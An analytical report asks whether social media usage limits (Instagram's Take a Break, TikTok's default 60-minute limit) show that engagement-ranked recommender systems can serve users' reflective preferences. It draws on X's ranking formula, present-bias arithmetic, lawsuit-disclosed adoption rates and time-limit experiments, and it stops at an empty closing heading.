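# Do usage limits on social media show that recommender systems can serve what users want on reflection?

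## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Self-limiting features are tools that social media companies build into their apps to let people restrict their own use, for instance by setting a daily limit or silencing notifications at night. These companies also run recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each person sees. Large social media platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means measured behaviour such as watch time, clicks, likes and return visits. The same app therefore ranks content to hold people's attention and offers them tools to limit their use.

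*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the observation that many users seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms. This report examines the claim that, if those users can set a limit on their use and the limit helps, a system built around engagement may also be able to serve what people want on reflection. The claim is vague because "system" might mean the whole app or only the software that ranks the posts, and because people want different things at different times of day.

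### How an engagement-ranked feed works

TikTok (2025) explains in its guide for parents that the For You feed recommends videos based on what a user has already engaged with, such as videos they have viewed, liked or shared. X, formerly Twitter, is a better example to work through because it has published much more detail, including a good deal of its code.

When someone opens X, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at about 1,700 in the version of the code that X released in 2025. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, sorts the candidates by their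 totals and shows the top ones. In the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, the formula is a single line:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The example below uses three posts, three actions and the weights X used in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report those weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The probabilities are invented. The last column repeats the sum with a reply weight of 5.0, the figure X published in August 2026, and the other two weights unchanged.

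| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score (reply = 13.5) | Score (reply = 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| A provocative political remark | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.715 | 0.29 |
| An explainer on mortgages | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.235 | 0.15 |

Under the 2023 weights, the political remark ranks first, even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. Cutting the reply weight puts the photo first, although nothing about the user has changed between the two columns. Li and Gao rightly distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the company's judgement about what each reaction is worth.

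Companies revise that judgement often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads the code X released in December 2026 and reports that a like was by then worth 0.708, while a predicted tap on "not interested" subtracted 55.72, as much as 78.7 likes would add. Outsiders should trust the general form of the formula much more than any particular number in it. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 release where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the public code did not contain. The August 2026 release did include the weights, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but nobody outside the company can easily confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

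Engagement optimisation, which ranks content by how much engagement it is likely to produce, usually also takes other signals into account. X gives negative weights to predicted blocks, mutes and reports. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula from a 2022 explainer by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, in which a share adds ten points and probable clickbait subtracts ten. Rankings can therefore reflect complaints and some estimates of quality. But a tap on "not interested" is a reaction to one post during a session, and does not show whether the person thinks the next day that the session was a good idea.

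### Five kinds of self-limiting feature

Tools for using an app less fall into five groups. Usage dashboards report time spent, reminders interrupt use, daily limits set an allowance, lockouts close the app for a period, and muted notifications remove the alerts that bring people back. Besides the type of tool, it matters at least as much who switches it on and who can override it. TikTok's guide, dated October 2025, has an example of each.

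| Kind | TikTok's version | Who switches it on | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage dashboard | Weekly figures on screen time | Goes to the user; parents with linked accounts can get reports | Nothing to override |
| Reminder | At 10pm, a guided meditation interrupts the feed | TikTok, for under-18s; adults choose | The user, by carrying on |
| Daily limit | 60 minutes a day | TikTok, for under-18s; adults choose | The teenager, by opting out |
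| Lockout | "Time Away" blocks the app during set hours | A parent | Only the parent |
| Muted notifications | Silence from 9pm (ages 13–15) or 10pm (16–17) | TikTok, for under-18s; adults choose | Adults at will; parents can set the schedule for teenagers |

Instagram and YouTube offer similar tools, and Apple and Google build them into their phone operating systems, where one limit can cover many apps.

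The 60-minute allowance is a soft limit, meaning that the user can dismiss it at once. TikTok clearly expects some teenagers to dismiss it, because it prompts those who opt out and then spend more than 100 minutes in a day to set their own limit. A hard limit is one that the user cannot lift at once or cannot lift alone. Time Away is a hard limit because a teenager can ask for extra time, but the parent decides.

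The 60-minute limit is also a default, meaning that it applies unless someone changes it. This makes the most obvious measure of success, the adoption rate (the share of eligible users who have a feature switched on), harder to interpret, because adoption starts at 100 per cent. A high rate then shows that few people opted out. They may have welcomed the limit, never noticed it, or found it so easy to ignore that it wasn't worth removing.

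### Momentary and reflective preferences

Suppose Anna opens TikTok at eleven at night, meaning to stay five minutes, and puts the phone down at half past twelve. We could judge what she wanted by what she did or by what she intended, and we would get different answers. A momentary preference is what a person chooses during use, while a reflective preference is what they endorse for themselves when they think about it away from the temptation. Economics and philosophy each have a standard way of drawing this contrast, and the two differ slightly.

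In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a small organisation made up of a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a doer, who takes the actions and cares only about the present. The planner can manage the doer by changing its incentives, so that indulgence becomes less pleasant, or by taking options away. Break reminders belong to the first method and lockouts to the second.

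Kleinberg and colleagues use a closely related model and illustrate it with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them before noticing. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A well-meaning host who infers preferences from behaviour will refill it. They argue that platforms make this inference all the time, and that it would go wrong even for a company that cared only about its users' happiness, though greed may make matters worse.

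The philosophical version comes from Harry Frankfurt, whose distinction Brown applies to feeds. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as Anna's wish not to want another video. Frankfurt's central case is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wanting not to be moved by the craving.

What the planner wants usually agrees with the person's second-order desires, but the two can differ. Someone may look forward all week to a Friday night of celebrity gossip, enjoy it as planned, and still wish they had different tastes. Their earlier and later choices don't conflict, but they don't endorse the taste behind them. Reflection also doesn't always favour less use. The owner of a new bakery might calmly decide that she ought to spend more time on Instagram. A reflective preference can also concern what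 the feed contains, and a person might be content with an hour a day if the feed showed different content.

Brown uses an example to argue that feeds miss these preferences. A user skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it. It may only have caught her eye, and she may think such videos are a waste of time. She may have hated it, or her husband may have started talking to her. The data would show the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown takes the general point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that one cannot infer people's preferences from their choices alone. Brown concludes that recommenders relying mainly on behavioral signals like watch time cannot track second-order desires.

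Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. The researchers surveyed users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared the posts in each person's "Following" feed with those in the ranked "For You" feed. The "For You" feed was more likely to boost posts that clashed with the person's values. This is some evidence of a gap between engagement and endorsement, but it doesn't measure that gap directly, because a thoughtful person may well want to read things she disagrees with.

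Brown's conclusion is a little too strong as a claim about behaviour in general, because some behaviour does express a considered view. Examples are deleting an app and setting a thirty-minute limit on a Sunday afternoon when no video is playing. Self-limiting features are relevant to the question because they produce one of the few records a platform has of what its users' planners might want. Critics dispute how much authority such second thoughts should have over first ones, but without some record of them there would be little evidence to draw on in that dispute.

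### Present bias, with numbers

Present bias is the habit of giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that choices made now differ from plans made earlier. Economists usually write it like this:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost felt now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those felt one day later, two days later and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the weight of benefits and costs by the same proportion for each further day of delay. The present-bias weight β further reduces the weight of all future benefits and costs, unless it equals 1, in which case there is no present bias. When β is below 1, a delay from today to tomorrow reduces the weight by a larger proportion than a delay from tomorrow to the day after, which creates the self-control problem.

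Give Anna a β of 0.6 and, to keep the sums short, a δ of 1. An hour of late scrolling is worth 10 to her while it lasts and costs her 14 the next day, in tiredness and a bad morning. On Monday she thinks about Tuesday night. Both the pleasure and the cost lie in the future, so the bias shrinks both:

0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 14 = −2.4

The total is negative, so she plans to stop. Then Tuesday night arrives. The pleasure is now immediate and only the cost is still to come:

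10 − 0.6 × 14 = +1.6

Anna scrolls, even though she has learned nothing new and her tastes are the same as on Monday. Only the date has changed. She breaks her plan only if β is below 10/14, or about 0.71. With a milder bias, meaning a higher β, she would have kept to it.

The example also shows roughly what a limit has to do. Suppose a message appears on Tuesday night and Anna must tap through it to continue. If her annoyance is less than 1.6, she taps through and carries on, so the limit annoys her without changing what she does. A soft limit like this can therefore work for people who are close to indifferent and fail for those who feel the strongest pull towards the feed, who may be the people who wanted help. A lockout that Anna arranged on Monday works however strong the pull is on Tuesday, because it removes the option to continue.

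A commitment device is a restriction that people place on their own later choices. Anna's lockout would be one, but TikTok's Time Away, as the parents' guide describes it, is not, because the parent sets it for the teenager. It may still be an excellent tool for carrying out the parent's plan.

Whether Anna asks for a lockout depends on whether she foresees her own bias. Economists call her sophisticated if she does and naive if she does not. A sophisticated Anna expects to give in on Tuesday and so has a reason to arrange a lockout, while a naive Anna, with the same bias, sees no use for one because she believes she will stop without it. Low demand for limits therefore does not rule out a serious self-control problem.

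### The claim in four steps

For usage limits to show that a recommender system can serve reflective preferences, four things have to be true.

1. People adopt the limits.
2. The limits change what people do.
3. Users endorse the change.
4. The recommender itself comes to serve the preference that the limits express.

Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for the next, and companies, critics and researchers often have data on only one or two.

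A usage limit can be widely adopted without changing behaviour. Every teenager on TikTok starts with a 60-minute limit, but all of them could in principle opt out or, like Anna, find the interruption too slight to matter. People can also keep to a limit on one app and spend the saved half-hour on another. The first company can then report a real fall in use, even though the person spends about as much of the evening on apps as before.

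People's behaviour can change without their endorsing the result. Time Away will cut a teenager's use during the blocked hours to nothing, whatever the teenager thinks of it. A limit that an adult sets for herself may also fail to give her what she wanted. Anna might spend twenty-five minutes on strangers' arguments, stop at thirty as planned, and find that the limit has cut off the videos her sister sends her, which were the part she valued. Minutes saved are easy to count, but finding out whether people are glad of them requires asking, preferably some time afterwards.

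Even if Anna keeps to thirty minutes a night and is pleased with the arrangement, the recommender may still be doing exactly what it did before. A time limit caps how long she stays but doesn't by itself change how the formula ranks what she sees. If the formula puts the political remark above the mortgage explainer, it can still do so with the limit in place. X's documentation lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, but the list doesn't include setting a time limit or being satisfied with a session afterward. A company could use the limit in its ranking, for example by giving less weight to content that tends to keep Anna past the time she chose. Counting the people who use limits can't show whether any company does this.

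To assess the claim, we need to know whether the benefit to Anna comes from the ranking formula or the limit, though the difference may not matter to Anna, who uses the whole app. A phone maker with no recommender of its own could have supplied the same limit, with the same effect on her evening. If the benefit would have been the same with the ranking software left unchanged, it is evidence about limits and doesn't settle what recommender systems can do.

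## How many people use the limits?

Very few people switch on a limit when they have to do it themselves. Most of the known adoption rates are below 2 per cent, and the highest is 8.7 per cent, for a setting that mutes Instagram's notifications. When the company switches the limit on for them, most people leave it on. Companies rarely publish these rates, so nearly all the known ones come from lawsuits, and most concern teenagers.

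### Instagram's Take a Break

In December 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, which shows people a message suggesting that they pause after scrolling for a set time. At launch, users had to turn the tool on in the settings and could choose a timer of 10, 20 or 30 minutes (Digital Trends, *Instagram's Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time*). In *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri (2021), called the early results encouraging because more than 90 per cent of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

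He did not say how many had set them. Figures emerged in August 2026 at a federal trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta, Instagram's owner, of misleading the public about the risks its apps posed to children. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, told the jury that almost no teenagers used the tool. Measuring their use of it had been one of his first tasks. A day later, the states' lawyers confronted Mosseri with an internal document containing a higher figure. The table lists these figures with one from an earlier court filing and the one in Mosseri's post.

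| Rate | What it counts | When | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2% | Weekly teenage users who took up the tool | 2022–23 | Volichenko's testimony |
| Under 0.165% | Teenagers who switched it on and then took the break (some reports: who switched it on) | 2022–23 | Volichenko's testimony |
| 0.4% | Teenagers who activated it | After launch, no date given | Filing by school districts suing Meta |
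| 1.8% | Teenagers who used it | Before it became a default in 2024, no date given | Internal Meta document |
| Over 90% | Teenagers who set the reminders and then kept them on | Early tests, 2021 | Mosseri's post |

News reports differ on what Volichenko's numbers mean. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* follows Bloomberg in giving 0.165 per cent as the share of teenagers who switched the tool on and then took the break, and adds that a later review found 0.2 per cent. MLex (2026) reported from the courtroom that two or three in every 1,000 regular teenage users used it, while Platformer gives 0.165 per cent as the share who enabled it at all. Reports also differ on the 1.8 per cent. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) gives it as the share who "actually used" the feature at one point, while SBS's *Meta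 touted its teen safety tool* gives it as the adoption rate.

The 1.8 per cent figure is nine times the 0.2 per cent figure. Part of the gap may be because they come from different dates, but they could also measure different things. The reminder appears only after a long enough session, so a teenager could have it switched on for weeks without taking a break because of it. If 1.8 per cent had the tool on and about a tenth of them took the break, both figures would be right. Platformer's account doesn't fit that explanation, though, and the reports don't resolve the difference. Both figures are low, and according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Mosseri himself accepted that use was in the low single digits before the tool became a default.

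### How 90 per cent and 1.8 per cent can both be true

At the higher adoption figure, 1.8 per cent, 1,800 out of 100,000 teenagers on Instagram switch the reminder on. If 90 per cent of those keep it, 1,620 still have it later. The other 98,200 never used it. At the lower figure, 0.2 per cent, 200 switch it on and 180 keep it. Mosseri's statement would be true in both cases because it gives a retention rate, which covers only the people who had already chosen the tool.

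Mosseri agreed in court that parents could not have known at the time that only 1 or 2 per cent of teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure. A parent reading his post could easily have taken "more than 90%" to mean that the feature was popular.

Even among the 1,800, the retention rate is a weaker measure of satisfaction than it seems, because keeping a reminder on takes no effort. A teenager who dismisses every reminder with a tap has little reason to turn it off in the settings, and would count as retained just like one who puts the phone down each time. Mosseri also didn't say how long the teenagers had kept the reminders on.

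### Did teenagers not want it?

Mosseri told the jury that use was low because "most teens didn't want it." He may be right, but the adoption rate can't establish this, because most teenagers did not know the tool existed. MLex (2026) quoted an internal document in which Meta's staff put awareness of Take a Break at 33 per cent of teenagers. The staff linked this to a policy of prompting few users, and seldom, to limit the effect on Instagram's overall use.

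If the awareness and adoption figures come from roughly the same period, then of every 100,000 teenagers, 33,000 had heard of the tool and 1,800 used it, or about one in eighteen of those who knew about it. So Mosseri is partly right, because most teenagers who knew about the tool chose not to use it. But we can't infer what the other 67,000 wanted from their not using a tool they had never heard of.

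Quiet Mode, which Instagram launched in 2023 to silence late-night notifications, had an adoption rate of 8.7 per cent according to the internal documents, nearly five times that of Take a Break. In the awareness survey, 44 per cent knew of "Quiet Time", presumably the same feature. If so, about one in five of those who knew of it used it, and greater awareness explains only a small part of its lead. A likelier explanation is that people mind silence less than interruption. Quiet Mode removes a prompt to open the app, whereas Take a Break prompts people to stop in the middle of something they are enjoying. This is a guess from two data points, and Volichenko testified that even Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app.

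Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, had two replies to the low figures. One was that a tiny percentage of Instagram's teenagers is still hundreds of thousands of people, which Volichenko accepted. If 0.2 per cent of teenagers used the tool, Instagram would need 100 million teenagers for 200,000 to be using it. PPC Land reports that Meta had at least 54 million active Teen Accounts (the restricted accounts it now gives under-18s) worldwide in April 2025, and 0.2 per cent of that is 108,000. But Meta has since claimed hundreds of millions of teenagers across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, so Stekloff's total is plausible if he meant the whole world. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the tool was useless, but it doesn't show that the tool's users were typical.

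His other reply was that Take a Break does not suit every pattern of use. Someone who opens Instagram fifty times a day for a minute each time may have a serious problem and never trigger a reminder. This is a good point, and it means that adoption should be measured among the teenagers the tool could have helped rather than among all teenagers. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares companies' official risk assessments with documents from the American lawsuits, cites a survey of Instagram users in nine countries. Nearly 20 per cent of respondents said they had a problem controlling their time on the app. If only the same share of teenagers had any use for a break reminder, and all 1,800 adopters were among them, the tool reached 9 per cent of that group. If half the group opened the app too briefly for the tool ever to help them, it reached 18 per cent of the rest.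 Even on these generous assumptions, more than four in five of the people it might have suited did not use it.

### When the limit is already on

Meta made Take a Break a default for teenagers in September 2024. It had earlier rejected the idea because it expected its audience figures to fall. Mosseri called the low initial uptake "entirely moot" after that change, and testified that use had since "significantly improved". The states' lawyer pointed out that Meta made the change only after the states had sued. The parties settled during the trial, so the court never ruled on which account was right. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press.

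The adoption rate from before the reminder became automatic matters a good deal for learning what people choose, because once a tool is on by default, its adoption rate mostly reflects the company's choice. The old rate hardly matters for a teenager who now gets the reminder automatically. TikTok's data show how much adoption rates can differ before and after a tool becomes a default. The TikTok and parental-supervision rates below come from Chapman and Steinberg, who took them mainly from the reports of experts hired by the plaintiffs.

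| Tool | On by default? | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit, 2024–25 | Yes | 77–91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks, 2024–25 | No | 1.4–1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders, 2024–25 | No | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram Quiet Mode | No | 8.7% |
| Instagram Take a Break, before September 2024 | No | 0.2–1.8% |
| Instagram parental supervision, US, March 2025 | No | 0.38% |
| Snapchat's Family Center (parental controls) | No | Under 0.33% |

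TikTok's default limit had at least fifty times the adoption of its optional breaks. The comparison is imperfect because the tools differ and the 77 to 91 per cent may cover only some users. Chapman and Steinberg describe the limit as a default for everyone, while TikTok announced it for under-18s. But no plausible difference in popularity would produce a gap that large. Between 20 and 59 per cent of TikTok users, depending on the expert report, had told the company they wanted more tools for managing their time. Only 37 per cent knew about the existing tools, and one of the experts counted seven steps to change the settings. Evidently, many people who say they would like a limit do not set one.

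Volichenko's team had relied on the same effect when it asked Meta to turn the feature on by default. In *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026), Volichenko explained that people are far more likely to use a feature they would have to turn off than one they would have to turn on. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, called the opt-in version "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting and those who did could snooze the reminder.

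Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds in the United States have kept the default restrictions of Instagram's Teen Accounts. The figure covers a bundle of settings, including who can contact a teenager and what content they see, so it doesn't measure the use of break reminders alone.

The larger problem is that teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 fourteen-year-olds would like the restrictions gone. Most of the 500 expect a refusal or don't want the conversation, so only 100 ask, and 30 parents agree. The other 970, or 97 per cent, stay in the restrictions, although half of the 1,000 wanted to leave. The published figure is therefore compatible with either widespread dislike or widespread approval. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds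 who keep the break reminder would be better evidence, since the permission rule doesn't apply to them, but Meta's 97 per cent excludes them. TikTok's 77 to 91 per cent is only slightly better evidence, because teenagers there can opt out of the daily limit by themselves but can also tap past it.

### Growth without a baseline

In 2023 TikTok reported that its prompts had helped increase the use of its screen-time tools by 234 per cent. Axios' *TikTok expanding time limits on app* reports the claim without a starting figure. A rise of 234 per cent multiplies use by 3.34, so use could have gone from 10 per cent of users to 33 per cent, or from 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent. Later rates for the optional tools suggest something closer to the second case. If around 1.5 per cent of users had adopted the tools after the rise, about 0.45 per cent had done so before it. The prompts may well have more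 than tripled the number of people using the tools, while nearly everybody still did not use them.

For YouTube, not even a growth rate is available. Its break and bedtime reminders are on by default for under-18s. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found no adoption figures in the risk assessment that Google, YouTube's owner, published under European Union law in 2025. In an internal discussion of that year's goals for teenagers' wellbeing, YouTube staff wrote that they did not know whether the reminders "work" and that they "haven't looked too deeply".

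### From adoption to minutes

Low adoption also caps how much a tool can change use across a whole platform, however well it works for the people who choose it. Suppose 0.2 per cent of users adopt a limit and each of them cuts 20 minutes a day, which is a generous assumption. The average reduction across all users is

0.002 × 20 minutes = 0.04 minutes = 2.4 seconds a day

At 1.8 per cent adoption it is 21.6 seconds. In TikTok's internal data, users it judged to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, and 2.4 seconds is about 0.04 per cent of that. Meta seems to have made a similar estimate. According to the school districts' filing, it predicted before launch that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use Take a Break, and expected the opt-in version to have no effect on total time spent.

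An average this small can include a real benefit for a few people. If one user in 500 saves 20 minutes a day and the rest ignore the tool, the average saving is only 2.4 seconds a day, but that one user still gets back about 120 hours a year. A default limit can reach nearly everyone and still change almost nothing. If 90 per cent of users have a limit, each needs to cut only 2.7 seconds a day to produce the same average.

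## Do the platforms' own limits cut time spent?

The platforms' own limits barely cut time spent, judging by the one company test whose result is public. When TikTok tested its default 60-minute limit on teenagers, their average use fell by a minute and a half a day. Academic experiments suggest that a limit can even lead people to use an app longer. Outside testers could not get some of Instagram's prompts to appear.

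### What happens at 60 minutes

TikTok puts a 60-minute limit on a fifteen-year-old's account by default. When the hour is up, the app asks for a passcode, which the teenager can enter to carry on watching. Keenan (2023), TikTok's head of trust and safety, announced the limit in *New features for teens and families on TikTok* and wrote that the passcode would require teenagers to make "an active decision" to continue. The hope, Maheshwari wrote in *TikTok Claims It's Limiting Teen Screen Time. Teens Say It Isn't*, was that the pause would act as a "speed bump".

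Since November 2025, the app has also offered people who reach their limit a link to a page of well-being tools (TikTok, 2025). If Leo is still scrolling at 10pm, the guided meditation interrupts his feed. Fortune reported that under-16s who keep scrolling after the meditation get a second full-screen prompt that is harder to dismiss. But Leo can get past all these interruptions himself unless a parent has set a lockout. Like the message that Anna taps through, they will probably stop him only on evenings when he was nearly ready to stop anyway.

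### TikTok's own test

The result of TikTok's test became public by accident. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024, and its lawyers blacked out parts of the complaint so badly that Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. A judge then sealed the whole document, but reporters had already read it. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, teenagers' average use went from 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with the time-limit prompts. The reduction is

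1.5 ÷ 108.5 ≈ 1.4 per cent

These figures come from one side of a lawsuit. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". The statement reporters quoted did not include a different figure for the limit's effect.

The news reports don't say how many teenagers took part, how long the test lasted or whether TikTok assigned them to the prompts at random. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes the two figures as use "beforehand" and use with the tool. If TikTok simply compared two periods, a school holiday could have moved the average by more than a minute and a half in either direction. The tool could also have had a large effect that went unseen, but only if something else raised use by nearly as much at the same time.

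If every teenager had stopped at the prompt, the average could not have been above 60 minutes, but it was 107. Much of the watching must therefore have happened after the limit or on accounts that had opted out of it.

An average also doesn't show who saved the time. If one teenager in 40 stopped at 60 minutes instead of watching for two hours, the average would fall by 1.5 minutes. It would fall by the same amount if every teenager stopped 90 seconds early, which would help no one. Still, 90 seconds is far more than the 2.4 seconds a day estimated earlier for a tool that few people switch on.

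TikTok's staff had reason to expect a small result. Allyn and colleagues quote an internal document stating that minors, unlike young adults, lack the executive function (roughly, the ability to plan and hold back impulses) to control their screen time. Yet the passcode leaves the decision to the minor. An executive also told coworkers that TikTok's separate break videos, which urge people to stop scrolling, were "not altogether effective".

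### When a limit becomes a budget

Three marketing researchers, Jackie Silverman, Shalena Srna and Jordan Etkin, have spent several years testing whether limits can backfire. Medical Xpress' *Want to spend less time online?* (2021) reported their early finding that people with an optional limit spent more time online than people without one. By 2023 they had a paper with ten experiments, "Does Setting a Time Limit Affect Time Spent?", and the November 2024 version, *Can Time Limits Increase Time Spent?*, analyses eleven. The details below come from the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi's account of the 2023 version, *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, which gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

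In one experiment, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a limit with TikTok's own tool and used the app for two more. The researchers took the times from the participants' phones rather than relying on memory. The most popular limit was 60 minutes a day, which 45 per cent chose, although most of them had been watching for much less than that. Only the 29 per cent who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes a day, cut their use.

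This evidence is realistic, but it only weakly supports a claim about cause. The study compared the same people before and after and had no comparison group without a limit, so anything else that changed between the first two days and the last two could have affected the result. The people who chose 40 minutes may also have been the most determined to cut down, and might have done so without a limit.

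The other experiments avoid these problems but resemble ordinary life much less. More than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between an enjoyable activity, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull paid one, such as transcribing text. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to set a limit on the enjoyable activity. The limits rarely reduced the time people spent on it and usually increased it, even though every extra minute cost them money. The result was the same whether the researchers suggested a limit or imposed one.

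The proposed explanation is that people treat a limit as a budget. Someone who sets aside $10 a month for coffee may feel free to spend all of it, even if they would otherwise have spent less. Similarly, if Leo usually watches for 35 minutes and has a limit of 60, he may feel at minute 35 that he has 25 minutes left. MSI, the institute that published the 2024 version of the research, says in its summary, *Do Online Time Limits Limit Time Online?*, that the limit signals "permission".

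Two results support the budget explanation. In one experiment, the time that people felt free to spend on Pinterest partly accounted for the extra time they spent there. In another, people felt better about additional minutes when these fell within a limit than when there was no limit. The second result is better evidence, since the first is only a statistical association and browsing for longer might itself have led people to report that they had felt freer to do so.

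Self-imposed limits can also backfire with money. In *When Budgeting Backfires*, Larson and Hamilton (2012) had already shown that shoppers who set themselves a price restraint can end up spending more. But they attribute this to shoppers thinking about price first, which leads them to concentrate on quality when they make the final choice. Their research therefore does not confirm that people treat minutes as an allowance.

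In a final experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to choose a limit of three to four minutes, to choose one of 10 to 40 seconds, or to have no limit. People with the 10-to-40-second limits did spend less time on the enjoyable activity than those with no limit. Because the assignment was random, greater determination can't explain the difference, though it could in the TikTok study.

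In a five-minute task, 10 to 40 seconds is 3 to 13 per cent of the available time. The same shares of a free four-hour evening would be 8 to 32 minutes. This rough comparison suggests that even 40 minutes, the lowest option in the TikTok study, may be too generous for many people. Whether a limit is low presumably depends on how much someone already watches, so a single default of 60 minutes could cut viewing for some teenagers and increase it for others. Nesi thinks the default is probably backfiring for those who would otherwise have watched for less.

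TikTok's small average could conceal exactly this. In the invented example below, half of all teenagers are light users and half are heavy users.

| | Minutes a day without the limit | Minutes a day with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Heavy users | 187 | 179 | −8 |
| Average | 108.5 | 107 | −1.5 |

Nobody outside TikTok can tell whether anything like this happened, but there is a reason to doubt it. The people in the experiments knew about their limits from the start, whereas a teenager who always stops after half an hour may never discover that he has one, and a limit he doesn't know about can't lead him to spend more time on the app.

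The experiments also suggest that users can misjudge whether a limit works. In one experiment, the limit increased the time participants spent, but only 8 per cent said so when asked. Most (51 per cent) thought it had reduced their time, and 40 per cent thought it had made no difference. A company that surveyed its users could therefore find that most believe their limits are helping when they are not.

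### When the reminder builds trust

Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan, also marketing researchers, found another way TikTok's tools can increase use. They tracked people's daily activity on the app to see how its reminders and time limits affected them. According to the University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025), participants who were less sceptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and stayed longer. These participants saw the company as more authentic for offering to help them stop. More sceptical participants largely ignored the reminders and showed no significant change.

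This finding deserves less weight than the randomised tasks. The university's account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and differences between subgroups often disappear when other researchers retest them. Galvan worries that children, who are usually less sceptical than adults, may be more vulnerable. But many of the participants were college students, and TikTok's own figures for teenagers show a slight fall in time spent.

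### Do the prompts appear?

A reminder can't reduce use if people never see it. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), testers set up teenage accounts on Instagram and checked seven features that Meta had announced for managing time. Five had major flaws or were no longer available, though Quiet Mode generally worked. In January 2024 Meta had promised a late-night prompt for teenagers who spent more than ten minutes on one part of the app, but the testers could not trigger it. They also spent between 45 minutes and an hour on single topics without receiving the promised suggestion to look at something else. The hourly reminder existed, but a teenager could snooze it for the rest of the day, and only a supervising parent could set an actual limit.

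Fairplay is an advocacy group that wants stricter laws, so it had an interest in finding failures. The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, carried out a broader audit and published it with Heat Initiative in June 2026. The researchers tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, as they explain in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Some dummy accounts imitated ordinary use, and others imitated a teenager trying to get round the protections. Only 35 features passed. Among the tools against compulsive use, such as time limits and break reminders, one in three passed, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern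 research finds*.

The companies disputed the results, but they agreed with the researchers about how break reminders work. Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, reports that users can snooze the prompts on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok and return to the feed. Meta and YouTube answered that they had designed the prompts this way, and that a teenager could not dismiss a limit set by a parent. The researchers had not tested parental controls. The prompts work if they are meant only as reminders, but not if they are meant to stop a teenager who wants to keep scrolling.

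Neither audit measured whether teenagers spent less time on the platforms. Testing with a dummy account can show whether a prompt appears, but not whether a teenager would follow it. A reminder that failed the audit because of its snooze button might still persuade some teenagers to stop, and one that passed might not persuade any.

The testers also disagree with Meta about whether Take a Break still exists. Mosseri testified that it had been a default for teenagers since September 2024, but Fairplay's testers found no such option in the settings in 2025 and received no prompt to turn it on. Ortutay (2026), in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, also describes it as a default, which teenagers can swipe away. Meta may have merged the old tool into the hourly reminder on Teen Accounts and kept the old name. If so, the company replaced a reminder that could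 come after 10 minutes of scrolling with one that comes after an hour, and the improvement in use that Mosseri described would be for a different tool.

### What the companies have not published

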